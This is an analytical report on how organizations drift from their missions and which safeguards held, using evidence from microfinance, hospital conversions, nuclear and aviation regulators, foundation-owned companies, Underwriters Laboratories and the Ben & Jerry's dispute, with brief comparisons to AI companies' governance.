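A hypothetical lender shows how much a finding of mission drift depends on the measure used. It starts with 10,000 poor clients who borrow $200 each. Eight years later it has 20,000 poor clients who still borrow $200 each, and 5,000 shopkeepers who borrow $1,200 each.

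| Measure | Start | Eight years later | Has it drifted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loan | $200 | $400 | Yes |
| Median loan | $200 | $200 | No |
| Poor people as a share of clients | 100% | 80% | Somewhat |
| Share of money lent to poor people | 100% | 40% | Badly |
| Number of poor clients | 10,000 | 20,000 | No, it has done more |

Every figure in the table is accurate, but an evaluator who picks the measure after seeing the results can reach almost any verdict. If the founders wanted to reach as many poor people as possible, the last row is the relevant one, and the shopkeepers may even have paid for the expansion. If they wanted an institution that worked only for the poor, the third and fourth rows are evidence of mission drift.

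The five measures also leave out the interest rate, so the lender could double it without changing anything in the table. Compartamos would have looked faithful to its mission by loan size, since it typically lent hundreds of dollars, but the interest it charged angered Yunus.

### Nonprofit lenders and banks

Cull and colleagues compared types of lender instead of following individual lenders over time. Their data, from 2002 to 2004, covered 346 lenders with almost 18 million borrowers. To compare loans across countries, they divided each lender's average loan by the income of a household poorer than about 80% of households in its country.

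| Median lender | Nonprofit organization | Bank |
|---|---|---|
| Average loan relative to a poor household's income | 48% | 224% |
| Women as a share of borrowers | 85% | 52% |
| Running costs per dollar lent | 26 cents | 12 cents |
| Interest rate after inflation | 25% | 13% |
| Subsidy per borrower | $233 | None |

The nonprofits charged more because a small loan takes nearly as much work as a large one. A high interest rate is therefore poor evidence of drift unless the lender's costs are known.

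More than half of the nonprofit lenders covered their costs, and these profitable lenders still made small loans (60% of a poor household's income at the median) and lent mostly to women (86%). The difference in customers was associated with being a bank rather than with making a profit. Unlike a nonprofit, a bank can pay its surplus to owners, who may then ask for more.

*Financial Performance and Outreach*, an earlier study of 124 lenders by Cull, Demirgüç-Kunt and Morduch, found that lenders could make money while serving poor people, but that there was a trade-off between profit and serving the poorest. Neither study shows drift directly, because a bank that lends to shopkeepers rather than the very poor may have done so since it opened.

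### Hospitals that became for-profit

Hospitals are a better test of how legal form affects an organization, because researchers can follow the same hospital before and after its form changes. Nonprofits and governments run about four-fifths of American hospitals, and hundreds have converted to for-profit status since the 1990s.

In a 2014 JAMA study, Karen Joynt, John Orav and Ashish Jha compared changes at 237 hospitals that converted to for-profit status with changes at others of similar size and teaching status in the same market. Profit margins improved by 2.2% at the converting hospitals and 0.4% at the others, according to The Incidental Economist's *What happens when hospitals flip to for-profit status?*. Death rates, other measures of quality, and the shares of poor and minority patients did not change noticeably. Jha concluded that legal form was "a distraction" for anyone who wanted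 better hospital care, as Harvard Gazette's *Hospitals converting to for-profit status show better financial health* (2014) reports.

The data don't fully support that conclusion. The study covered patients on Medicare, the federal insurance mainly for people aged 65 and over, and had no reliable measure of charity care. Free treatment for the uninsured is one of the first things a profit-seeking owner might cut. Older studies, mostly of conversions in the 1990s, tended to find higher mortality.

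*Corporate Behavior When Running the Firm for Stakeholders* (Herpfer, Lin and Maturana, 2024) used a larger sample and measured more of the unprofitable work. It followed 5,064 hospitals from 1991 to 2019, 509 of which converted. Converting hospitals spent less on emergency rooms and treated fewer patients on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes, which usually pays hospitals less than their costs. They also cut back on social workers and added intensive-care beds for surgery, which is lucrative. Nearby nonprofit hospitals then saw more emergency patients.

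These results are compatible with the 2014 study, because a hospital can turn away Medicaid patients and shrink its emergency room while the share of poor people among its Medicare patients stays the same. Herpfer and colleagues found no change in local death rates either, though they could test this only in areas with a single hospital.

Hospitals usually convert when they are running out of money, so a hospital that cuts services after converting might have cut them anyway. To account for this, the researchers used differences in how hard state laws made conversion. They scored each state from 0 to 3, with one point each for requiring approval from the attorney general, approval from another agency, and a "certificate of need", a permit for major investments and changes of ownership. Hospitals converted less often in stricter states. Comparing states should therefore show the effect of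 conversion itself, provided the laws affected hospitals' behavior only through conversion.

Certificates of need make that assumption less plausible, because they also control investment directly. The estimated effects are also suspiciously large, so their direction is easier to believe than their size. A moderate rise in the likelihood of being for-profit (one standard deviation) was estimated to lower emergency spending by $55,000 per bed, when the average hospital spent about $40,000. Herpfer and colleagues suggest that the laws mostly affected hospitals in deep financial trouble, which might react more strongly.

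The same study contains rare evidence on which legal safeguards slow conversions. Laws that let officials veto a conversion reduced the number of conversions. Laws that required only advance notice, public hearings, a nonbinding opinion from the attorney general or later monitoring had no detectable effect. Hearings may still improve the terms of a deal, but the researchers did not measure this.

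Boards probably don't explain why nonprofit hospitals did unprofitable work. Lewellen, Phillips and Sertsios (2025) found in *Control Without Ownership* that nonprofit hospital boards have weaker incentives and less industry expertise than for-profit ones, and that a hospital's nonfinancial performance has no bearing on whether another organization takes it over. Herpfer and colleagues point to the tax code, because many of the services that hospitals cut when they converted to for-profit status had been required for their tax exemption. After converting, the hospitals lost tax breaks, grants and donations, and their overall profits did not rise significantly.

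On this reading, a nonprofit hospital keeps to its mission partly because the government pays it to and specifies what it must do in return. That works for emergency rooms, which officials can see and count. Writing similar requirements for the safe development of a new technology would be harder.

### Larger changes in control

*The Impact of Privatization* (Duggan, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) covers 258 hospitals that passed from government to private control between 2000 and 2018. Profitability rose because the new operators employed fewer people, raised prices and picked more profitable patients. Hospitals in the affected areas admitted fewer low-income patients overall. By the end of the period, the privatizations were causing about 920 additional deaths a year and saving local governments $694 million a year, or roughly $750,000 per additional death.

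Private equity firms, which buy businesses with investors' money and a lot of debt, put hospitals under stronger pressure for returns. Jake Miller's *Deaths Rose in Emergency Rooms After Hospitals Were Acquired by Private Equity* describes a study that compared 49 hospitals bought by such firms with 293 similar ones. Emergency-room deaths among Medicare patients rose by seven per 10,000 visits, from a starting rate of 52. The purchased hospitals had cut spending on emergency-room salaries by 18%, which the researchers think is the likely cause. *The Impact of Private Equity Hospital Acquisitions on Maternal Health* (Jiao, 2025) found that the share of local Medicaid births at 66 purchased hospitals fell by 12%.

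Private equity's effects varied. *Private Equity Acquisition in Primary Care and Avoidable Hospitalizations* (Dixit, Philips and colleagues, 2026) found no meaningful change in how often Medicare patients were hospitalized after private equity firms bought primary care practices.

In all these comparisons, part of the apparent effect of a legal form may come from the kind of organization that chooses it. *Observational Evidence of For-Profit Delivery and Inferior Nursing Home Care* reports that some measures of quality fell at nursing homes that became for-profit. Homes that became nonprofit generally improved, but the improvement had begun before they converted.

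The hospital studies give stronger evidence that profit-seeking owners cut unprofitable services than that they endanger the patients they keep. Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model predicts that owners will cut services first, because patients and insurers notice bad surgery sooner than they notice a missing social worker.

### Responsible Care

The large-sample study closest to hazard control is about a voluntary program rather than a set of organizations. American chemical manufacturers launched Responsible Care in 1989, a few years after a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members promised to improve their environmental and safety performance. Lenox (2004) recounts in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* that the industry was responding to its bad public reputation.

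King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the promise made a difference. The industry as a whole was polluting less over time, which Lenox put down mainly to public pressure and greater efficiency. But members improved significantly more slowly than the industry, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

This does not show that joining made companies dirtier, because a company that expects to clean up slowly has more reason to want the program's good name. Lenox lists this adverse selection among the standard problems of self-regulation. Free riding is another. A bad accident harms the whole industry's reputation, so each member gains from the others' efforts even if it makes none. King and Lenox concluded that effective self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions.

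The voluntary safety frameworks of AI companies face a similar problem, although those companies publish more about their shortcomings than outsiders could learn from a membership badge. In the chemical study, outsiders could measure pollution at both members and nonmembers, but nobody yet has a comparable measure for AI companies.

### When failures are rare and catastrophic

Hospital researchers could detect seven extra deaths per 10,000 visits because they had data on more than a million visits to the purchased hospitals and six million to the others. No dataset of comparable size exists for reactor meltdowns, laboratory-made epidemics or disasters caused by AI.

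Suppose ten organizations each guard against a different disaster, which has a one in a thousand chance of happening each year if the organization does its job well. The chance that none of the disasters happens in 20 years is about 82%. If all ten organizations drift and the risk triples, that chance is still about 55%, so a clean record over two decades is more likely than not in either case. To reliably distinguish a group that has drifted from one that hasn't by their accidents, researchers would need around 30 disasters in total, which at these rates would take about 7,500 combined years of operation in each group.

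They would have to rely on earlier signs instead, such as near misses and overdue inspections. As with the lender, each of these signs can improve while the danger grows, and an organization that knows which sign outsiders are watching can improve that one. It would be safer to choose several in advance.

Averages are also less useful when one failure can outweigh all the successes. If 95 of 100 hospitals maintained their standards after converting, that would be good news, because the other five could harm only their own patients. But if five of 100 laboratories working with a dangerous virus lowered their standards, one of them could start an epidemic that reached everyone.

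The rate at which other organizations change their legal form is also hard to apply to organizations founded to restrain a dangerous technology. About 10% of the hospitals followed by Herpfer and colleagues became for-profit over 29 years, usually because they were failing. OpenAI changed its form while it was growing fast and investors were eager to buy in. It is also now structured more like a foundation-owned company (a business that a nonprofit foundation controls) than like a converted hospital.

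The mechanisms of drift in these studies are more likely than the rates to apply to organizations that restrain a dangerous technology. Lenders moved toward richer clients when owners wanted more profit or costs rose, and hospitals under new owners cut work that nobody paid for. Both kinds of organization get frequent feedback, since loans go unpaid and patients complain, die or go elsewhere. An organization that guards against a rare disaster doesn't get such feedback, so its drift could plausibly go further before anyone corrected it. None of these studies can test that, because they measured only outcomes common enough to count.

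## Separating the regulator from the promoter: before-and-after comparisons

Reactor meltdowns, oil-well blowouts and airliner crashes are too rare to study with the statistical methods researchers use on hospitals. To learn whether a regulator does better without a duty to promote its industry, researchers have to compare what particular agencies did before and after a government separated the two jobs. These comparisons are weak evidence because governments replaced rules, budgets and leaders along with the structure. A disaster also often prompted the separation, and public anger would probably have made most regulators stricter for a while anyway.

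### The American split of 1974

President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on 11 October 1974, splitting the Atomic Energy Commission into two agencies that opened the following January (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing and inspection. The other agency took the laboratories, the weapons work and the development of new reactors, and became part of the Department of Energy in 1977. Critics of nuclear power had wanted to end the conflict of interest between promoting the technology and regulating it. President Nixon had proposed the split in June 1973, and after the Arab oil embargo began that October he pressed Congress to pass it quickly, partly to get plants licensed faster.

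Nixon's bill would have renamed the old commission and kept its regulatory division intact, according to the Senate Committee on Government Operations' *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974). The regulator would have relied on outside contractors or the promoter's staff for safety research. The committee insisted that the regulator have its own research office. Regulatory staff would grow from 1,400 to 1,923 in a year, and the operating budget from $54.4 million to $125.4 million. Safety research, which the promotional side had managed until then, accounted for $53 million of the new total. The rest of the budget would grow by about a third.

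The research office addressed a weakness of the old commission, which had diverted safety money to breeder reactors. The Act also made companies report defects promptly and made the NRC tell Congress and the public about abnormal events at plants, neither of which the 1957 reforms had required.

### Three Mile Island

The NRC began with largely the same staff and rules as the division it replaced. Walker and Wellock judge that its safety decisions were harder to override for the sake of development, and one early episode supports their view. A study that the old commission had ordered concluded in October 1975 that reactors were far less dangerous than fires, dam failures or earthquakes. Some experts objected that the study had missed many possible accident paths and that its data did not support its summary. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its full endorsement of the summary. An agency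 that also had to promote reactors would have had good reason to keep that endorsement.

Two months later, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The emergency cooling system started as designed, but the operators misread their instruments and cut its flow sharply. About half the core melted. The containment building held and very little radioactivity escaped, but about 144,000 people left their homes. The NRC had concentrated on the danger of a large pipe breaking. Similar small malfunctions had happened at other plants, but nobody had put the reports together.

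A presidential commission found that some senior NRC officials still had the old promotional attitude four years after separation changed their legal duty, and that they had sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety. Inspectors relied heavily on the companies' own records. Officials could label a fault shared by many plants "generic" and license each plant without resolving it.

Other faults had little to do with promotion. The NRC paid more attention to equipment than to the people who operated it, and its enormous rulebook encouraged companies to follow it instead of thinking about safety. This is goal displacement, which Merton would have expected in any bureaucracy, with or without a dual mandate.

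The NRC then suspended new operating licenses for almost a year, demanded better training for operators, put at least two inspectors at every site and created an office to study malfunctions. These reforms came within a few years of the accident, so the accident explains them better than the split does.

Complaints of deference continued. In *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1999), the watchdog group POGO accused the NRC of letting serious safety problems go unfixed for years. Events at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio soon supported the charge. In late 2001 NRC staff wanted the reactor shut by the end of the year so the company could look for cracks, but they let it run until February. Workers then found that acid had eaten almost through the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin steel lining. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had allowed the delay largely to spare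 the owner expense. The old commission had made a similar choice at Lagoona Beach, when it still had a duty to promote nuclear power.

### The case against the old NRC

President Trump made the opposite complaint in May 2025 in Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. According to the order, the government authorized 133 reactors between 1954 and 1978 that were later completed, but it has authorized few since, and only two of those have entered commercial operation. Trump blamed officials for trying to protect Americans from "the most remote risks" while ignoring the harm, such as air pollution, caused by other energy sources.

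The figures are a poor before-and-after comparison. The NRC opened in 1975, so it issued some of the early permits itself. Walker and Wellock report that utilities ordered no new plants between 1978 and the Chernobyl accident in 1986, which left the NRC no newly ordered reactors to license. It still allowed more than 40 reactors to begin full-power operation in the nine years after August 1980. *How the NRC lost its independence* (Camacho, 2026) reports that Ed Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists blames the lack of new plants on cheap natural gas and a shortage of financing. Slow licensing was probably one of several causes, since Walker and Wellock also describe the complexity of licensing as a major deterrent to utilities by the late 1980s.

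Trump's point about other sources of energy is stronger. Suppose a safety rule prevents one death but delays a reactor that would have replaced a coal plant whose smoke kills twenty people. A regulator whose only duty is nuclear safety has no reason to count those twenty deaths. The old commission's officials made a similar argument against separation in 1956.

In *Why the US must protect the independence of its nuclear regulator*, former NRC chairs Burns, Macfarlane and Meserve (2025) defend the agency's record by noting that no one has died from radiation at an American civilian reactor in the NRC's 50 years. This comparison is weak too, because radiation from the power plants that the old commission licensed had not killed anyone either.

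### From limiting less to facilitating

Congress had already accepted part of the case against the NRC. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 required the agency to update its mission statement and to regulate in a way that "does not unnecessarily limit" nuclear energy. In January 2025 the NRC published a new statement that made it part of the agency's mission to "enable" the safe use and deployment of nuclear technology. Commissioners David Wright, a Republican, and Bradley Crowell, a Democrat, led the work. This change was not drift, because lawmakers from both parties ordered it.

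Trump's order went further by stating that the NRC's mission "shall include facilitating nuclear power". An agency can avoid limiting nuclear power unnecessarily and still leave promotion to others. The order also criticized the NRC for not "efficiently promoting" nuclear energy, a job Congress took away from the regulator in 1974. A president cannot repeal the 1974 Act by order, but he can change how officials use the discretion the law gives them, as Schlesinger did in the other direction in 1971.

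### Who directs the NRC

In February 2025 Trump ordered independent agencies to send their significant draft rules to a White House office for review. If the NRC and that office disagree, the president decides. Commissioners also stopped publishing their votes on these rules, as the chair, Ho Nieh, confirmed in the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works' *Hearing to Examine the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission’s Proposed Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). The review has not always sped up rulemaking. The commissioners were ready to publish a draft rule on fusion machines in May 2025, but it went to the White House in July and was still there in February 2026.

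On 13 June 2025 the White House dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner and former chair, by email. The 1974 Act lists inefficiency, neglect of duty and malfeasance as grounds for removing a commissioner. According to Burns and colleagues, the White House stated no justification, and Hanson called his dismissal illegal.

Annie Caputo, a Republican commissioner who had long wanted looser rules, resigned that summer, citing family reasons. Three unnamed people told Camacho that the president's personnel director had made it clear to Caputo at a White House meeting that the energy secretary was in charge. If their account is right, the department that promotes nuclear power was directing the regulator, which Congress split the old commission to prevent. Caputo's views show that someone can favor both lighter regulation and an independent regulator.

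An Energy Department lawyer also sits with two senior NRC officials on a committee that oversees the rewriting of the rules. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse called it a "covert commission within a commission". Nieh replied that the committee manages a project, that the commissioners may reject its advice and that the NRC makes its safety decisions independently. In June 2026 he again defended the agency's autonomy, but argued that regulators had to act faster because demand for power was soaring (Acharya, 2026, *‘Independence does not mean isolation’*).

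One rule gives Nieh some support. Trump's order told the NRC to look only at new risks when reviewing a reactor design that the energy or defense department had already tested. The final rule is more cautious, as Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) explains. Applicants may use the departments' test results, but they must still meet all NRC requirements and identify any differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety.

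The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's existing rules assume that any dose of radiation does some harm, in proportion to its size, so plants must keep exposure "as low as reasonably achievable" and not merely below a fixed limit. Critics argue that nobody has measured harm at very low doses, and an executive order from Trump called the assumption unsound. The NRC had rejected petitions to abandon the assumption in 2021. In January 2026 the Energy Department dropped the "as low as reasonably achievable" principle for its own facilities, partly to influence its discussions with the NRC, and in July the NRC proposed dropping it too. The regulator was following the promoter, although both were carrying out the same president's policy. New evidence about low doses would have been a better reason for the NRC to reverse its 2021 decision.

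### Faster licenses and fewer staff

So far, the measurable results concern speed. The NRC (2026) reported that in the order's first year it renewed the licenses of 18 reactors, one in under 12 months, and issued its first construction permit for a commercial advanced reactor in decades. On 9 November 2026 it approved a four-reactor plant at a Dow chemical site in Texas, on an 18-month schedule. In *Reactor Permits Pile Up Under Trump as Democrats Prepare to Take Over*, August (2026) notes that Dow has not committed to building the plant. This fits Lyman's view that licensing was not the only obstacle.

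The order deserves only part of the credit. TerraPower, which received the advanced-reactor permit, said that the NRC had begun to improve four or five years earlier. The industry had also pushed for reform for years before the ADVANCE Act. In Nuclear News' *Nuclear EOs* (2026), Maria Korsnick, who leads the industry's main trade group, argues that efficiency often improves safety by keeping reviewers focused on the most important risks. She may be right, but a faster review does not show that the reactor is safer.

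The order sets an 18-month deadline for reviews of new reactors and enforces it by capping the hourly fees that the NRC can charge. If the cap on a review is $10 million and thorough work costs $12 million, the NRC must find $2 million elsewhere or do less work. Holmstrom and Milgrom warned about this arrangement, which strongly rewards the duty that is easy to measure. The agency has also lost staff. Crowell told senators in May 2026 that 510 employees had left in 16 months and 59 had been hired. Matthew Marzano, a commissioner who once operated reactors, warned that schedule pressure might start to drive outcomes.

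The NRC was also narrowing two of the reforms that Clinton Anderson won in 1957. Its outside safety panel is to focus on "truly novel or noteworthy" reactor technologies and other significant safety issues, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). Contested public hearings, which often took years, should finish in about a year, or six months in the simplest cases. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026) adds that hearings will start while the staff are still reviewing the application. Both changes might save time on familiar designs without much loss, but outsiders will have less time to find problems the staff missed.

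The order's deadline for the whole rewrite was 23 November 2026, though Nieh had warned that some rules would take longer. In September, a letter to Nieh published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) questioned whether the NRC had studied the combined effect of changing 47 regulations at once, and requested the formal objections that NRC staff had filed. Those objections would be among the best early evidence on safety, because staff can object years before a weakened rule contributes to an accident.

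### Offshore drilling after Deepwater Horizon

The Minerals Management Service, part of the US Interior Department, leased the seabed to oil companies, collected billions of dollars a year from them and inspected their rigs. In April 2010 a blowout on the Deepwater Horizon rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed eleven workers, and oil poured into the sea for 87 days. The next month the interior secretary, Ken Salazar, ordered the agency split up. By October 2011 separate offices handled leasing, safety and revenue.

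Inspectors no longer worked for the people who sold the leases, but both groups still answered to the same secretary. The presidential commission on the spill had wanted a safety director with a fixed term to protect against political pressure, but Congress did not create one. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office found that the new safety bureau's reorganization had not fixed long-standing weaknesses in its investigations and enforcement. In 2019, after a presidential order to ease burdens on energy companies, the bureau relaxed parts of the well-control rule it had issued three years earlier.

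The Interior Department had also tightened its standards for wells and made companies adopt safety management systems, so a fall in accidents would not show that separating the leasing and safety bureaus worked. The first Trump administration considered reuniting them but did not, and they were still separate in 2025. Because a secretary's order separated the bureaus, a later secretary could reunite them the same way.

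### Japan after Fukushima

Before the Fukushima accident of March 2011, Japan's nuclear inspectors worked for an agency inside the industry ministry, which promoted nuclear power. A parliamentary investigation blamed the accident on collusion among the government, the regulators and Tepco, the company that ran the plant. In September 2012 a new Nuclear Regulation Authority, with five commissioners and affiliated with the environment ministry, took over. The law that set it up restricted its staff's return to the ministries that promote nuclear power.

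The regulator's conduct changed more in Japan than in the American cases. The authority issued stricter standards in 2013 and applied them to existing plants, which the NRC had been reluctant to do before Three Mile Island. Japan had 54 reactors before the accident, and only 14 had restarted by the end of 2025. In 2021 the authority barred Tepco from running its largest plant because of security failures, and it kept the ban in place for more than two years. In 2024 it refused to let a reactor at Tsuruga restart because an active fault might lie beneath it.

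Lawsuits and local opposition also kept reactors closed, and even the old agency would probably have become stricter after such an accident. But the authority itself refused to let the Tsuruga reactor restart more than a decade after the accident, when the government wanted more nuclear power.

The industry ministry has regained some control. In 2023 parliament moved the limit on reactors' operating lives from the nuclear safety law to one that the ministry administers, which allows some reactors to run for more than 60 years. The authority approved the matching safety rules by four votes to one. The dissenter, the geologist Akira Ishiwatari, objected that neither new scientific findings nor safety had prompted the change.

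### The Federal Aviation Administration

Congress changed the instructions of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, but never divided the agency. From 1958 the FAA had to promote aviation as well as keep it safe. In May 1996 a ValuJet airliner crashed in Florida, killing all 110 people on board, and later that year Congress removed the duty to promote aviation. The law still required the FAA to encourage aviation's development. Legislators said they wanted to correct a public impression and did not expect the agency to reorganize.

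After the 1996 law, the FAA kept letting manufacturers' employees do much of the work of certifying their employers' aircraft, as it had for decades. Congress encouraged it to delegate more, most recently in October 2018. That month a Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, and in March 2019 another crashed in Ethiopia. The two crashes killed 346 people. In both, software that relied on a single faulty sensor repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down. Congressional investigators found that Boeing had withheld important information from the FAA and that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own engineers at Boeing's urging.

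The FAA depended on Boeing for engineers who understood the company's aircraft, and deleting a word from the law did not reduce that dependence. In 2020 Congress addressed the problem more directly by giving the FAA more control over the company employees who act on its behalf. A new board for dangerous biological research would also depend on the organizations it oversees for expertise.

American flying became very safe after 1996. From February 2009 until January 2025, no large US passenger airline had a crash that killed more than one person. Better training, warning systems and shared reports of near misses all contributed, so the change in the FAA's mandate accounts for little of the improvement.

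### How long separation lasts

| Regulator | Who changed it | Later weakening | Who could undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear | Congress, 1974 | White House control of rules from 2025 | Congress in law, the president largely in practice |
| US offshore drilling | Interior secretary, 2010–2011 | Looser rules on wells in 2019 | Interior secretary |
| Japanese nuclear | Parliament, 2012 | Industry ministry gained control of operating lives in 2023 | Parliament |
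| US aviation | Congress, 1996 (wording only) | Not applicable, since it never separated the jobs | Congress |

Separation's clearest achievement was giving safety officials their own budget and a single legal duty. That made it harder for an agency's leaders to sacrifice safety to their own construction program, as the Atomic Energy Commission had done. Separation did not stop officials from sparing companies expense or give them expertise that only the industry had.

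The US nuclear regulator has been legally separate from nuclear promotion for more than 50 years, but its independence from the White House weakened within months in 2025. Trump reduced that independence through orders, a dismissal and a review office, without merging the regulator and the promoter. A White House that wanted stricter rules could use the same means. Statutory separation therefore protects well against an agency's own leaders, but much less against a president who wants faster growth.

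Democrats will take control of Congress in January 2027 and can demand to see the commissioners' votes and the staff's objections. Democrats would need a law to protect commissioners from dismissal or exempt their rules from White House review, and Trump would have to sign it or two-thirds of both chambers would have to override his veto.

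## Ownership, independent boards and outside enforcement: which safeguards held

Governments can split an agency in two, but the founders of a private company must protect its purpose in other ways. They can give the controlling shares to a foundation, write a guarantee into a contract or let rival companies inspect the company. They can also rely on courts, attorneys general and the company's staff to object when managers abandon the purpose.

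### Companies that foundations own

Denmark has long experience with foundation-owned companies, such as the brewer Carlsberg and the drug maker Novo Nordisk. Typically, a founder gives the controlling shares to a foundation whose charter requires it to keep the company going. The foundation has no owners, so no one, including the founder's heirs, can sell it to a bidder. It also needs a state authority's approval to change its charter.

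*Industrial foundations as long-term owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) compared foundation-owned companies with Danish companies that had other kinds of owner. Foundations kept their companies for longer, and those companies replaced managers less often, borrowed less, scored higher on an index of long-term behavior and were more likely to survive. Their *Corrigendum* (2019) disclosed that nine industrial foundations, including Novo Nordisk's, had helped to pay for the research. That does not make the findings wrong, but researchers without such funding should repeat the study. Some of the differences may also exist because founders gave foundations companies that were already unusually sound.

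As with the International Atomic Energy Agency, an organization's survival does not show that it has kept its purpose. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* describes preserving a company as the most important goal of industrial foundations, so they succeed if the company lasts. But one Danish foundation has long been a leading owner of Scandinavian Tobacco Group, a cigar maker, and stable ownership does not make cigars safer.

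Foundations can overrule managers. Novo Nordisk's foundation holds about a quarter of the company's shares but about three-quarters of the votes. In October 2025, after the company lost ground in weight-loss drugs, the foundation forced a change of board to improve the business, and the chair and six other directors left. OpenAI's foundation also has decisive votes despite owning a minority of the shares, but it is not publicly known to have used them against the company's commercial interests.

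### Underwriters Laboratories

William Merrill, an electrical engineer, founded Underwriters Laboratories (UL) in Chicago in 1894 to test electrical equipment. Fire insurers paid for the work at first, and they wanted honest results because they had to pay when bad wiring burned down a building. Manufacturers' fees later replaced the insurers' money, so UL then depended on the companies whose products it could fail.

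UL's commercial arm, UL Solutions, went public in April 2024. All the shares sold came from its nonprofit parent, which kept control through stock with ten votes a share. The parent also publishes UL's safety standards, so it now profits when manufacturers pay UL Solutions to test products against them.

UL Solutions' *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives its mission as "Working for a safer world since 1894" and counts more than 80,000 customers. UL Solutions (2026) reported revenue of $789 million for the last quarter of 2025. At that rate the average customer pays about $39,000 a year, so the company could fail almost any one customer's products without losing much revenue. Every laboratory still has a reason to be lenient, because manufacturers can switch to a competitor, but UL's mark is worth paying for only while retailers and building inspectors trust it.

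Manufacturers can also cheat on safety tests without corrupting the organization that runs them. In 1980 the new owner of Federal Pacific Electric, which made circuit breakers, disclosed that the company had obtained UL's approval by improper means. UL had approved breakers that had not honestly passed its tests.

The best evidence on certifiers' fees comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid the firms that audited their pollution. These auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. In a two-year experiment, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues (2013) selected some plants at random, assigned each an auditor, paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund and sent other teams to recheck some of its readings. Auditors working under these rules were 80% less likely to pass a plant falsely, and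 the plants then polluted less.

Random selection rules out the explanation that cleaner plants preferred honest auditors. But the experiment simultaneously changed who paid the auditors, who chose them and who checked their work, so it cannot show which change mattered most. UL also has a valuable reputation to lose, unlike most local auditors.

### Ben & Jerry's

Ben & Jerry's used a contract to try to protect its mission from its owner, Unilever. Its founders, Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield, have said that corporate law forced the company to accept Unilever's bid in 2000. Page and Katz's *Freezing Out Ben & Jerry* (2010) concludes that the law almost certainly did not. If that is right, the directors gave up the company's independence, a stronger protection than the contract, because they misunderstood the law.

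The merger agreement (*Exhibit (2)(b)*) gave Ben & Jerry's a board dominated by independent directors who would choose their own successors. Unilever could remove one of them only if a majority of the independent directors asked it to in writing. The board had "primary responsibility" for the social mission and could stop the chief executive from launching a product or approving an advertisement that a majority reasonably thought would damage the brand's integrity.

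Unilever kept control of finances and operations. It hired and fired the chief executive after consulting the directors, and it made the final decision on the annual business plan. The company had to give to charity, including through the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, for at least ten years. After that, Unilever could end the payments if the foundation's work was no longer "reasonably acceptable" to it.

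Page and Katz explain that the contract also had to give someone the right to sue, because the old shareholders would have no standing after the merger. Food Online (2000) reported that two directors would have the power to sue Unilever at Unilever's expense.

The arrangement held for two decades, and Fortune's *They ain't got no soul* (2026) reports that people cited it as a model. In the Ben & Jerry's Foundation's court filing, *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026), the directors say they prevented the closure of a Vermont factory and resisted cheaper ingredients. This is one side's account, but it suggests the board did more than issue statements.

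Relations between Ben & Jerry's independent board and its owner, Unilever, broke down over sales in the Israeli-occupied West Bank. Fortune reported that the board voted 5–2 in July 2022 to sue Unilever, with Unilever's two appointees opposed. The parties settled that December, and Unilever again promised to respect the board's authority. The directors allege that Unilever then blocked a call for a ceasefire in Gaza and a post that mentioned Donald Trump, and drove out a chief executive who had cooperated with them. Unilever denies censoring the company and says the chief executive resigned voluntarily.

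In December 2025 Unilever spun off its ice-cream brands as a separate company, Magnum. Ben & Jerry's had supplied 1.8% of Unilever's revenue but would supply almost 14% of Magnum's, according to Ynetnews' *Unilever-backed audit finds deficiencies in financial controls, governance at Ben & Jerry's Foundation*. Any sales the brand gained or lost over its politics would therefore matter almost eight times as much to its owner.

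Magnum changed the bylaws instead of using the removal clause. It limited directors to nine years, counting years already served, and asked them to sign a new code of conduct. Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026) reports that six of the board's eight members had gone by late January 2026, leaving two with links to Magnum or Unilever. Magnum presents the changes as good governance. It has also accused the former chair, Anuradha Mittal, of "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional" conduct, according to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026). Mittal is suing Magnum and Unilever for defamation.

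On 21 August 2026 federal judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the directors' ten claims and part of an eighth. He ruled that the "plain meaning" of the merger agreement gave them no right to sue on the company's behalf, even over the appointment and removal of directors. They may still challenge the new eligibility rules and sue on their own behalf over missed payments, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026). The directors had argued that, under this reading, only Unilever or a chief executive it had appointed could sue Unilever on the company's behalf.

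Five days later Ben & Jerry's named three new directors and signaled that it would replace its foundation. Cohen said the appointments were improper, while the company said they followed the merger agreement (Wells-Spackman, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*). The old foundation, which has lost its funding, announced in July that it plans to suspend operations on 31 December unless it wins in court (Ben & Jerry's Foundation, 2026). Magnum blames the trustees for ignoring an audit's findings, in a reply quoted in Just Food's *Ben & Jerry's Foundation says operations at risk unless funding restored*.

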